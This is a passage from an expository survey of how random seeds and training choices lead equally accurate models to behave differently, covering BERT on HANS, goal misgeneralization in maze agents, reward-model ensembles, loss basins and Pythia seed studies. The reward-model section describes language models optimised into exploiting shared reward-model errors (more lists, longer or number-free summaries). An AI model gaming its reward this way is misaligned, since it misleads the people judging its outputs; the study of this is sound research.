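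In the other task, the model had to work out which person a pronoun referred to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0 to 96.5 per cent, but the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among models of different types, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. The rank correlation between accuracy and reliance on gender was 0.21 in the first task and 0.08 in the second, so a model evidently does not need the stereotype to score well.

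Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed contributed. To separate their effects, D'Amour and colleagues compared the variance between groups of models from different pretraining runs with the variance within each group. The ratio would be about 1 if the pretraining seed made no difference. It was 9.7 for sentence similarity and 7.9 for pronouns, where models from the same pretraining run visibly clustered together. Most developers download and fine-tune a single pretrained model, so they see only part of the variation no matter how many times they repeat the fine-tuning.

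### A doctor visits a lawyer

A test of simple grammar shows how far language models can diverge when only the seed changes. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned a single pretrained BERT 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. The training data came from MNLI, a large collection of such pairs.

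On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and two models gave the same answer on an average of 93.1 per cent of pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, there were 6,526 that every model got right and 526 that every model got wrong. With error rates of about 16 per cent, two models could have disagreed on up to 32 per cent of pairs. They disagreed on an average of 6.9 per cent, which means that the models shared most of their errors.

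The stress test, HANS, checks whether a model relies on shortcuts. In MNLI, a hypothesis that follows from its premise tends to share many words with it, so a model can do well with the word-overlap heuristic, the rule that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of the premise's words. But "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", and a model that always follows the rule gets every such pair wrong.

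On these swaps of subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with an average of 19. Random guessing would give 50, so most of the models seem to have relied on the shortcut, though to very different degrees. Because HANS counts only two possible answers and the worst model got every pair wrong, it disagreed with the best model on 66 per cent of the pairs, nearly ten times the average disagreement on MNLI.

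The models differed this widely in only one of HANS's six main categories, the one where the word-overlap heuristic fails. Their scores there ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. Performance was fairly stable in the other five. In three of these, the shortcuts lead to the right answer, and every model scored at least 93 per cent. In the remaining two, other shortcuts lead to the wrong answer, and no model scored above 14 per cent in one or 24 per cent in the other.

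Averages over a category can hide variation, however. Accuracy ranged from 14 to 70 per cent across models on pairs such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran", although accuracy on the category as a whole was stable. The models were also consistently poor on some pairs. None scored above 4 per cent when the premise was a passive sentence, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", and the hypothesis reversed the roles, as in "The senators helped the managers".

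McCoy and colleagues attributed the spread to the many equally low points on the loss surface, and guessed that repeating the pretraining might widen it. D'Amour and colleagues followed up with their 100 large BERT models. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent, while HANS scores varied with both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds and had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with MNLI scores.

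BERT is small and old by current standards, and seed experiments of this kind on recent large language models are scarce. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. When judging whether a film review was positive, two runs agreed 98.1 per cent of the time. On COPA, a small test of reasoning about cause and effect, they agreed only 67.6 per cent of the time, but accuracy also varied a lot between seeds, so those runs were not equally good models. Zhou and colleagues used only ordinary test data, and their results don't show how newer models with equal scores behave on shifted inputs.

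### Yellow lines and yellow gems

Seeds can also change what an agent pursues. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to train agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered the agents a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agents reliably went to the gem. Several seeds gave the same result, which suggested that such agents go by colour rather than shape.

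Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the experiment in a simpler maze, which cut a training run from 40 hours of computing to 40 minutes. They trained more than 1,000 agents and recorded which object each agent reached first in 1,000 test mazes and how many steps it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps and a random one about 96, so the step count separates agents that pursue an odd goal from agents that can't find their way through the maze.

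Most of the first 100 agents chose the yellow gem over the red line, as in the original study. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line while others still chose the gem, and they mostly kept their ability to navigate. The shapes had not changed, so a simple preference for colour or for shape could not explain the split.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of it to the way computers store images. An agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so during training an agent can find the yellow line equally well in either the red grid or the green one. To an agent that relies on the green grid, a green line looks just like its old goal. In the red grid, the green line hardly stands out, but the yellow gem does.

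They checked this with 100 new agents trained against black backgrounds. Offered a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly. Their choice explained 56 per cent of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unaccounted for. The researchers suspect that the background textures had biased most of the earlier agents toward the same choice on the red-line test. If so, agents trained from different seeds in the original study agreed because of the objects they happened to be offered, and a green line would have divided them.

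A few agents were outliers. For example, of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one seed in 512 behaves like this, a researcher has about a 2 per cent chance of seeing it in ten training runs and about a 9 per cent chance in 50. The rate is very uncertain because it rests on one agent, and anyone who searches through 11 tests of 512 agents will find something unusual.

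Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their five-by-five maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything about shape, and that pure colours are rare in real images. They also think repeating such an experiment on the most advanced AI models would be infeasible. An explanation of one such model's behaviour may therefore describe only that training run, not the training method.

### Small shifts aimed at one model

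Pixelation and new cameras affect every model at once, but D'Amour and colleagues proved that some shifts harm one model much more than another that is equally accurate on held-out data. They studied a simple two-layer network in which the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second layer. As the network and the dataset grow large together, two independent draws of the first layer give models with the same held-out error. Yet for any one draw, there is a small, constant change to the inputs that can triple that model's error but barely affects a model from another draw.

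Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, looked for similar differences in trained image networks. They used a program that tries to prove that no small change to an image alters the network's answer. Formally, for an image x and a limit ε, it tries to show that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which no input value differs from x by more than ε,

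where f(x) is the label that the network gives. Certified robustness is the share of test images for which the program finds a proof.

Ten small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, each with a different seed, had an average accuracy of 99.47 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At ε = 0.007, their average certified robustness was 54.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Ten networks trained to spot frost in photographs of Mars varied by 0.198 points in accuracy and by 4.9 to 11.8 points in certified robustness, depending on ε.

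The spread for digits is far too large to be chance, which with 100 test images per network would give a standard deviation of at most about 5 points. The Mars result is much weaker evidence of real differences between networks, since the spread was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six values of ε. Le and Cao also split their 100 images into halves and checked whether networks that did well on one half did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 for digits but fell as low as 0.31 for Mars, as we would expect if chance explained much of the Mars spread.

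Le and Cao call the work preliminary, and it has two limitations as evidence about robustness. The program stopped after five minutes per image, so a network with a low score may be hard to analyse rather than fragile. Le and Cao also compare the spread among their networks with the gains of 2 to 10 points that 11 papers claimed for new methods without giving confidence intervals. But their networks had ordinary training, and networks trained specifically for robustness may vary less.

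### Models of human preference

A reward model is an imitator whose target is human judgement. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a model to predict the choice. They then use its scores to improve a language model. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, the usual assumption is that

probability that people prefer y2 to y1 = σ( r(x, y2) − r(x, y1) ),

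where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters. A reward model could add 100 to every score for one prompt and make exactly the same predictions, so even unlimited comparisons would not identify the scores themselves.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, removed this ambiguity with a small penalty that keeps the scores in each pair centred on zero, then studied the remaining disagreement. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, judging how helpful a chatbot's replies are, and checking whether a summary is faithful to its source. Held-out accuracy was nearly equal within each group of 25, with a standard deviation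 of 0.3 to 1.2 points.

The reward models diverged once the researchers used them to choose answers. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for chatbot replies, and at every model size. Reward models from other pretraining runs also gave the winner markedly lower scores than the model that had picked it. Those from the same pretraining run scored it higher than those from other runs did, which suggests that they shared some of the picking model's errors.

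Eisenstein and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained the language model itself to earn high scores. As training went on, the reward models' rankings of its answers increasingly diverged, especially when the penalty for departing from the original language model was weak. The training itself shifts the inputs, because it moves the language model towards answers that the chosen reward model overrates. A reward model that matches human choices well on ordinary answers can therefore judge new ones poorly once another system is optimised against it.

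Averaging the scores of several reward models helps if their errors differ. For Reddit summaries at the largest of the three sizes, best-of-n with one reward model beat the original language model on 85.3 per cent of prompts. Averaging five reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3 per cent, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90 per cent. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human choices, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the models it was judging. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, they found more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

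Averaging cannot remove an error that all the reward models share. About 8 per cent of the chatbot replies in the human data were lists. After training against the average of five reward models, roughly half were, and three of the five had the same effect when used alone. Reddit summaries doubled in length, while summaries trained for faithfulness became shorter and dropped their numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer to get wrong. In these cases, a developer who checked whether the reward models agreed would have found no warning. *Helping or Herding?* also shows that the choice of seed matters for such a check, because models that share their pretraining are likely to share more of their mistakes. The same applies to the ensembles that need less compute, which *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews, including one whose members share most of a single network and differ only in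 their last layer.

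## What decides which equally good model a training run returns?

Reward models from the same pretraining run seemed to share some of their mistakes, which suggests that the starting weights affect which model training returns. This can happen in the earlier regression on two identical variables, x1 and x2, because any two weights that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly.

At each step, gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input. Because the two inputs are always equal in the training data, both weights change by the same amount, so training corrects their sum without changing their difference. A run that starts at (1, −1) therefore ends at (2, 0), and the starting weights determine the model's predictions on inputs where x1 and x2 differ.

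The order of the rows has no effect here, since each row changes both weights by the same amount. In a neural network, the update from an example depends on the current weights, so an early step can alter all the later ones. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) cites earlier research which found that training becomes stable to noise after an unstable early period.

### Random features

D'Amour and colleagues work out an exact case for the two-layer network whose vulnerability to small, targeted shifts came up earlier. The network computes

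f(x) = θ · σ(W·x).

Here x is a list of d input numbers, and W is a table of random weights that turns them into N new numbers, the random features. The function σ is fixed (it might replace negative numbers with zero), and training adjusts only the final weights θ. The true answer is a linear function of x.

If N is larger than the number of training examples, infinitely many choices of θ can fit every example perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from θ = 0 returns the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the regression above, that solution is (1, 1), whose sum of squares is 2, compared with 4 for (2, 0).

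This rule gives exactly one θ for each W, but the resulting function depends on W. Suppose that one random draw turns the regression's inputs into the features x1 and x1 + x2, and another turns them into x2 and x1 + x2. In both cases, the smallest weights that fit the data are 0.4 and 0.8. The first model then computes 1.2·x1 + 0.8·x2, and the second computes 0.8·x1 + 1.2·x2. Both are exactly right whenever x1 = x2, but on the shifted input (1, 0) they return 1.2 and 0.8.

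In the very large networks that D'Amour and colleagues analyse, models from two draws of W have the same held-out error, but their predictions differ almost as much as that error allows. This is why a small shift can triple one model's error and hardly change the other's.

Such a shift is unlikely to occur by accident, because finding it requires knowing the W of the model it targets. But the result shows that a fixed rule for choosing among perfect fits can still leave the choice arbitrary, here because the rule applies to random features.

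### Loss basins

For networks that train every layer, exact results like this are hard to obtain. Researchers instead study the loss surface, which is the loss L as a function of all the weights. They take two trained networks with weights θA and θB and test the networks on the straight line between them:

θ(α) = α·θA + (1 − α)·θB, for α between 0 and 1.

If the loss never rises along the line, the two networks are linearly mode-connected. If it does rise, there is a barrier, whose height is

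max over α of [ L(θ(α)) − α·L(θA) − (1 − α)·L(θB) ].

A basin is a region of weights with no barriers, or only negligible ones, between its members.

Two networks in the same basin can still behave differently. The regression weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) do, even though every point on the line between them fits the training data perfectly. Networks in different basins can also behave identically. If a model computes w²·x and the right answer is x, then w = 1 and w = −1 give the same function, but the midpoint w = 0 always returns zero. Large networks have many duplicates of this kind, because swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves the function unchanged. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether different basins correspond to different behaviour.

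Studies of image classifiers had mostly found that, after allowing for such swaps, training runs end in a single basin. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found more than one basin for text models. They used the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI. For each pair, they measured the largest barrier in the ordinary MNLI loss on any stretch of the line between the two models. A clustering algorithm then sorted the models into two groups using only these barriers. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets, in percentage points. The second row covers HANS pairs on which the word-overlap heuristic fails.

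| Test | Larger group (88 models) | Smaller group (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out | 84.4% (0.2) | 83.9% (0.2) |
| HANS, word overlap | 30.1% (11.0) | 9.6% (3.3) |

Models in the smaller group treat a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. Those in the larger group are more sensitive to syntax, but they tend to follow another shortcut, the rule that a premise implies any complete phrase or clause inside it. The smaller group does better on HANS pairs that break this rule.

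The groups also differed slightly on held-out data. Their half-point gap on MNLI is 2.5 times the spread within a group, so choosing the top scorer would favour the syntax-sensitive basin. In a second task, recognising duplicate questions, the held-out gap was even larger relative to that spread, so the basins there partly separated better models from worse ones.

Longer training did not merge the two groups. During fine-tuning on the duplicate-question task, models near the middle of a basin moved further into it, and only some near the boundary crossed into the other. The groups largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues changed the starting point by first training the small classifier on top of BERT, with everything else frozen, and then fine-tuning the whole network. The first stage has no separate basins, so every run starts the second from about the same place. Pretraining also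 matters, since RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but more pretraining, showed no clear groups.

Data order alone may sometimes be enough to send a run to a different basin. In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, Juneja and colleagues varied only the data order, and one of 48 models ended outside the main basin. That model also scored highest on sentences from unfamiliar sources, though a single model is weak evidence.

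The basins are separate only along straight lines. Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between them on which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant while the loss on the HANS word-overlap pairs rose. Many sets of weights that rely on the shortcut therefore have nearly the same MNLI loss as the syntax-sensitive models, so that loss cannot explain why most training runs ended in the syntax-sensitive basin.

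In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) examined where in the networks the difference lies. They took the ten best and ten worst of the same models on the word-overlap pairs, and built hybrids by joining the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. When the join was in the lower three-quarters of the network, hybrids did almost as well on MNLI as intact models, whichever groups their parts came from. When the join was higher, accuracy fell significantly for hybrids that mixed the two groups, but hardly at all for the others. The models therefore seem to process text in compatible ways for most of their depth and to diverge near the top, where the newly initialised classifier sits.

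### Starting weights, data order and dropout

A seed usually sets several random choices at once. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* separates three of them using pools of 100 networks. Only the starting weights varied in the first pool, only the data order in the second, and only dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) in the third. All three varied in the fourth. The researchers repeated this on three tabular and two image datasets.

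The researchers measured three kinds of multiplicity. Solution-space multiplicity is the number of networks in a pool whose accuracy is within a margin of the best. Predictive multiplicity is the share of test cases on which at least two of those networks disagree. Decision-basis multiplicity occurs when networks give the same answer but appear to base it on different input features. The researchers estimated it from how much the networks' most influential features overlapped.

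On the tabular data, varying the starting weights generally produced fewer networks near the best accuracy than varying the data order or dropout, but those networks disagreed more and shared fewer influential features. Varying everything at once produced a pool of networks that closely resembled the one from varying only the starting weights. A developer who reshuffles the data but keeps the same starting weights could therefore find many good models and still miss most of the disagreement.

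The three sources differed much less on images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, predictive multiplicity reached about 50 per cent, although accuracy within each pool had a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. As with ambiguity, a photograph counts towards this figure if even one network's prediction differs. The study used one type of network for tables and another for images, so its results don't show whether the data or the network design accounts for the contrast between them.

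### Choices made by the developer

Decisions that seem routine can have the same effect as changing the random seed. In genetics, for example, a polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Some variants occur together so often that their effects are hard to separate, so developers group them and keep one representative per group. D'Amour and colleagues used the records of mostly British volunteers in the UK Biobank to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with different representatives.

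The scores performed about equally well on held-out British volunteers, but their performance varied far more on volunteers classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. A standard rule for picking representatives did slightly better than random picks on the British volunteers and no better than the rest on the non-British group.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, examined larger choices: the size of a language model, how long to train it and which training algorithm to use. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on ordinary text, so it is hard to tell whether two models have both reached it. Liu and colleagues therefore generated three datasets, using a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (a process that moves between unseen states and emits a word from each) and OPT, an existing language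 model. They knew the true probability of each word in these datasets, so they could calculate the minimum loss for models trained to fill in missing words.

They then tested what else the models had learned, mainly with a linear probe. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the frozen model's internal representations, for instance to identify part of a sentence's grammatical structure. Among models with almost the same pretraining loss, larger ones did better on the probe, by 6.9 percentage points when the training text came from the grammar, 4.5 when it came from the hidden Markov model and 2.0 when it came from OPT. The models trained on OPT's text imitate OPT, so even a nearly minimal imitation loss did not determine how useful their representations were for another task.

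The next table compares three ways of reaching nearly the same loss on the grammar data, where the minimum is 3.196. The standard and sabotaged models have the same design and 235 million parameters each.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Probe, task A | Probe, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Sabotaged training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

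Liu and colleagues trained the sabotaged model with an added objective designed to hurt performance on later tasks without raising the loss. The lookup table is a hypothetical model whose internal representation is the list of correct word probabilities. It has the best possible loss and the worst probe results. This failure differs from the disagreements on shifted inputs because Liu and colleagues mostly tested text of the same kind as in training. The models' word predictions on that text could be practically identical, and the differences appeared only when someone built on their internal representations.

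### Flat minima and simple functions

Liu and colleagues suggest that standard training ends at better models because it drifts towards flat minima, places where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Each training step uses a small random batch of text, and since the missing word is never fully predictable, the steps remain noisy even at the minimum loss. The noise is stronger in directions where the loss surface curves more. Liu and colleagues prove that, for very small steps, its average effect is to move the weights along the set of minima according to

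dθ/dt = −¼ · ∇ Tr(H(θ)).

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace Tr(H) adds up the curvature over all the weights. The gradient ∇ is taken only along the set of minima, so the loss stays at its lowest value while the curvature falls.

The measurements fit this account. On another grammar task, the standard model had a curvature of 8.0 and a probe accuracy of 55.7 per cent, while the sabotaged model had a curvature of 19.3 and a probe accuracy of 50.2 per cent. When Liu and colleagues continued training after the loss had stopped improving, curvature fell, and probe accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the grammar data and 4.0 on the hidden Markov data.

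They also prove a link between flatness and behaviour in a tiny language of matching brackets. A network can predict a hidden bracket by subtracting the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones, or it can get the same answers from a large set of random features. The flattest solution uses the counting method. With enough examples, it also transfers to counting mismatches in random strings, most of which are not valid sentences of the language.

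Juneja and colleagues, however, found that sharpness, a measure related to flatness, poorly predicted which fine-tuned BERT models relied on word overlap. The basin a model was in predicted this much better. The two studies' results are compatible because they measured curvature differently and tested different abilities, but they give no reason to expect the flattest model to do best on every stress test.

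Another proposal is that training favors simple functions because it tends to find a simple rule before a complicated one. This can help or hurt, since a simple rule may be wrong, like the word-overlap heuristic, or right, like counting brackets. Whatever selects the model is a property of the training procedure, as is a decision to start a student near its teacher's weights, and it can't be identified from the final loss. A developer who sees only the losses 3.204 and 3.206 can't tell which model came from sabotaged training.

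### The mix of training data

The make-up of the training data can also decide between rules that fit equally well. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary verb is also the main one, so a rule that moves the first auxiliary to the front and a rule that moves the main one give the same question. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only moving the main auxiliary gives a grammatical question. The training questions were all ambiguous in the first way, so both rules scored 100 per cent on held-out data. On a stress test of unambiguous sentences, the correct rule scores 100 per cent and the first-auxiliary rule scores zero.

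The models were also trained to copy statements unchanged. These statements never showed how to form an ambiguous question, but they largely determined which rule the models used for questions. Qin and colleagues varied how many of the copied statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", and trained 50 models with different random seeds on each version of the data. All 50 failed to learn the correct rule when no copied statement had such a clause, but the models strongly favoured that rule when every copied statement had one.

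With a mixture of both kinds of statement, the outcome depended on the seed. Some runs settled on one rule and finished at about 0 or 100 per cent on the stress test. Others never settled, and their stress-test accuracy kept swinging during training while held-out accuracy stayed perfect. For those runs, the stopping point is as arbitrary as the seed, because stopping a few thousand steps later could return a model that behaves quite differently.

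The variety of grammatical structures also mattered. When all the copied statements had the clause in the middle but used fewer than five distinct structures, models learned to handle those structures and did not extend the rule to new ones. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, models reliably learned the correct rule. But when 99 per cent of the statements pointed to the first-verb rule, greater variety among the remaining 1 per cent made models settle on that wrong rule more consistently. These were small models with a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues warn that the findings may not carry over to larger ones.

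*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of the same pattern in a more realistic model. The researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with about half a billion parameters, and replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random ones. They then continued training it on news text and multiple-choice questions, with 80 runs for each data mix, each starting from different random weights. When questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most runs scored near zero because they did not produce answers in the required format. At 10 per cent, some runs scored near zero and the rest scored at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When questions made up more than 20 per cent of the data, all 80 runs scored around that level or higher. These results show that a change in the data can alter the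 odds of each outcome, while the seed determines which one a particular run gets. The runs at 10 per cent are not an example of predictive multiplicity in the strict sense, because they were not equally good at answering questions.

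## Does disagreement shrink as models and datasets grow?

Most of the models compared so far are small or old, and changing the data in the Qwen experiment removed much of the variation between runs. Larger models trained on more data might therefore agree more often. Some of the measured variation between seeds may also come from the test set rather than from real differences between the models.

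### Lucky seeds

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. To test whether the high-scoring runs were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test photographs into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half beat the average by only 0.02 percentage points on the second.

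The reason is that a run's errors on different photographs are almost independent. For example, 36.2 per cent of the runs labelled one photograph correctly and 60.7 per cent labelled another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 22.0 per cent of runs would get both right, and 21.8 per cent did. Each run therefore behaves as if it tossed a differently weighted coin for every photograph, and its score depends partly on how the tosses fall. Jordan subtracts this luck to estimate how much the error rate would vary on unlimited data from the same source:

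true variance ≈ n/(n − 1) · [ Var(test error) − (1/n²) · Σ Var(errorᵢ) ].

Here n is the number of test photographs, errorᵢ is 1 if a run gets photograph i wrong and 0 otherwise, and the variances are taken over runs. The sum gives the variance that independent coin tosses would produce. The observed standard deviation was 0.149 points and coin tosses would give 0.145, which leaves a true standard deviation of only 0.033 points. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the observed standard deviation was 0.118 points and the true standard deviation was 0.034.

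The seed hardly affects how well these networks do on ordinary inputs, but it changes which inputs they get wrong. After a longer training schedule on CIFAR-10, two runs disagreed on 5.19 per cent of the test photographs. Multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 was enough to cause disagreement on 5.14 per cent.

Those figures are close to the networks' error rate, as Jiang and colleagues (2021) predicted. Jordan gives a short proof that the average disagreement between two runs equals their average error rate if, whenever 30 per cent of runs label a photograph "cat", 30 per cent of such photographs really show cats, and likewise for every other percentage and label. Better models should therefore disagree less on ordinary inputs. The condition holds only approximately, and the ResNet-50 and BiT models described earlier disagreed less than their error rates would predict.

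A larger model can be less stable across training runs. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The true standard deviation in accuracy was about 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 points for BERT-large, a hundredfold difference in variance. Some BERT-large runs scored more than 15 points below others, so these models were not equally good. Training several BERT-large models and keeping the best could improve accuracy, but doing the same with BERT-base would achieve almost nothing. Jordan calls the instability pathological and cites earlier advice to raise the learning rate gradually at the start and train for longer.

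Shifted inputs are the other exception. For the ImageNet networks, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds, excluding luck with the test images, was 0.18 points on ObjectNet and 0.26 points on a collection of sketches. With a standard deviation of 0.26 points, the best and worst of 50 runs would differ on average by more than a point. Seeds therefore produce real differences on shifted inputs, though the differences in overall accuracy are small for these two collections.

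### Accuracy on the line

Models that do better on held-out data usually also do better on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a strong, roughly linear correlation between accuracy on the two in tests on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. The pattern held across network designs, hyperparameters, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

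Among Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet networks, a network's accuracy on one test set barely predicted its accuracy on another. For nine of the ten pairs of test sets, one score explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the other. For the remaining pair, in which both test sets contain many sketches, it explained 14 per cent.

These findings are compatible because Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality. Suppose each extra point of held-out accuracy adds one point on sketches, and the seed adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. A model with 80 per cent held-out accuracy will then beat one with 60 per cent by about 20 points on sketches, and the effect of the seed will be too small to see on the graph. But if two runs differ only in seed, their true held-out accuracies typically differ by a few hundredths of a point. The trend then explains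 less than 2 per cent of the variation in their scores on sketches, and the seed explains the rest. Even two models at the same point on the line can classify different images correctly, as on ObjectNet.

The linear relationship does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificially damaged photographs and for a collection of tissue images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the correlation can become negative when the training data are noisy and the inputs contain nuisance features, which have no bearing on the right answer. Shortcuts such as word overlap can also make the correlation negative.

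Developers would like to use such regularities to predict accuracy on shifted inputs without labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes predicting it from how often pairs of models agree. But *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of prediction methods, found that current ones fail when groups in the data have a strong spurious correlation with the label.

### Fifty small language models

The best public evidence on language models comes from Pythia, a family of models built for research on training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten runs per size, each with a different random seed. Every run used the same collection of English documents, which contains 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

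Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers were much less so. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5 on two sets of science questions. If chance agreement is 25 per cent, as for random guesses among four options, two models trained with different seeds gave the same answer to about 62 per cent of the questions. κ had peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The researchers suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong default answer at that point.

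Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size. Their losses spiked during training and their accuracy fell suddenly, so ordinary monitoring would have caught them. Their weight statistics diverged from those of the other runs long before accuracy fell, but predicting final performance reliably required at least 120,000 steps of data, which is too late to save much computing.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size and compared the probabilities the models gave to every possible next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If one model gives token s the probability p(s) and the other gives it q(s), then

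KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) · log( p(s)/q(s) ),

with the sum running over all tokens. It is zero if the models give identical probabilities. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of held-out text, and found four phases:

| Phase | Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Little; all tokens are about equally likely |
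| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Falls quickly | How common each token is, regardless of context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Rises quickly | How to use context, in different ways |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | How to continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text |

The models' loss at imitating people's writing fell throughout, even while their predictions were diverging. This can happen if the models start with the same error. Suppose the correct probability for a word is 0.9 and two models both give it 0.1. If one later gives it 0.6 and the other 0.8, both are more accurate, but they now disagree.

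Larger models reconverged faster in the last phase. The smallest barely reconverged, and their seeds ended training about as far apart as they had started. This is the most direct evidence that size reduces disagreement, but the improvement was uneven. Seeds agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "she". On rare tokens they finished further apart than before training, and even at 410 million parameters they were no closer on nouns than at the start. Common tokens dominate the average, so a developer who tracks only the average could miss lasting disagreement on rare words.

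Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same pattern when models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The last two phases also appeared in copies of BERT. They caution that their text sample was small and all in English, and that the gradual rise in learning rate at the start of training may have affected the early phases.

Some evidence suggests that models trained from different seeds also develop similar internal organisation. Van der Wal and colleagues found that linear probes could extract grammatical information about equally well whatever the seed. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied four seeds of a much smaller model, with 3 million parameters. For each token, they measured how the prediction depended on each attention head, a component that selects which earlier tokens to draw on. When they plotted tokens with similar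 patterns of dependence close together, the same kinds of token appeared in the same regions for all four seeds. They report some differences between seeds. Because the comparison is largely visual, it could also miss a difference that matters only for unusual inputs.

### Skills that only some seeds learn

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested the same 50 Pythia runs for particular skills. In one test, the prompt lists the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and the model has to continue with 9. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, depending on the seed. All ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned earlier on average, although the timing still varied between runs.

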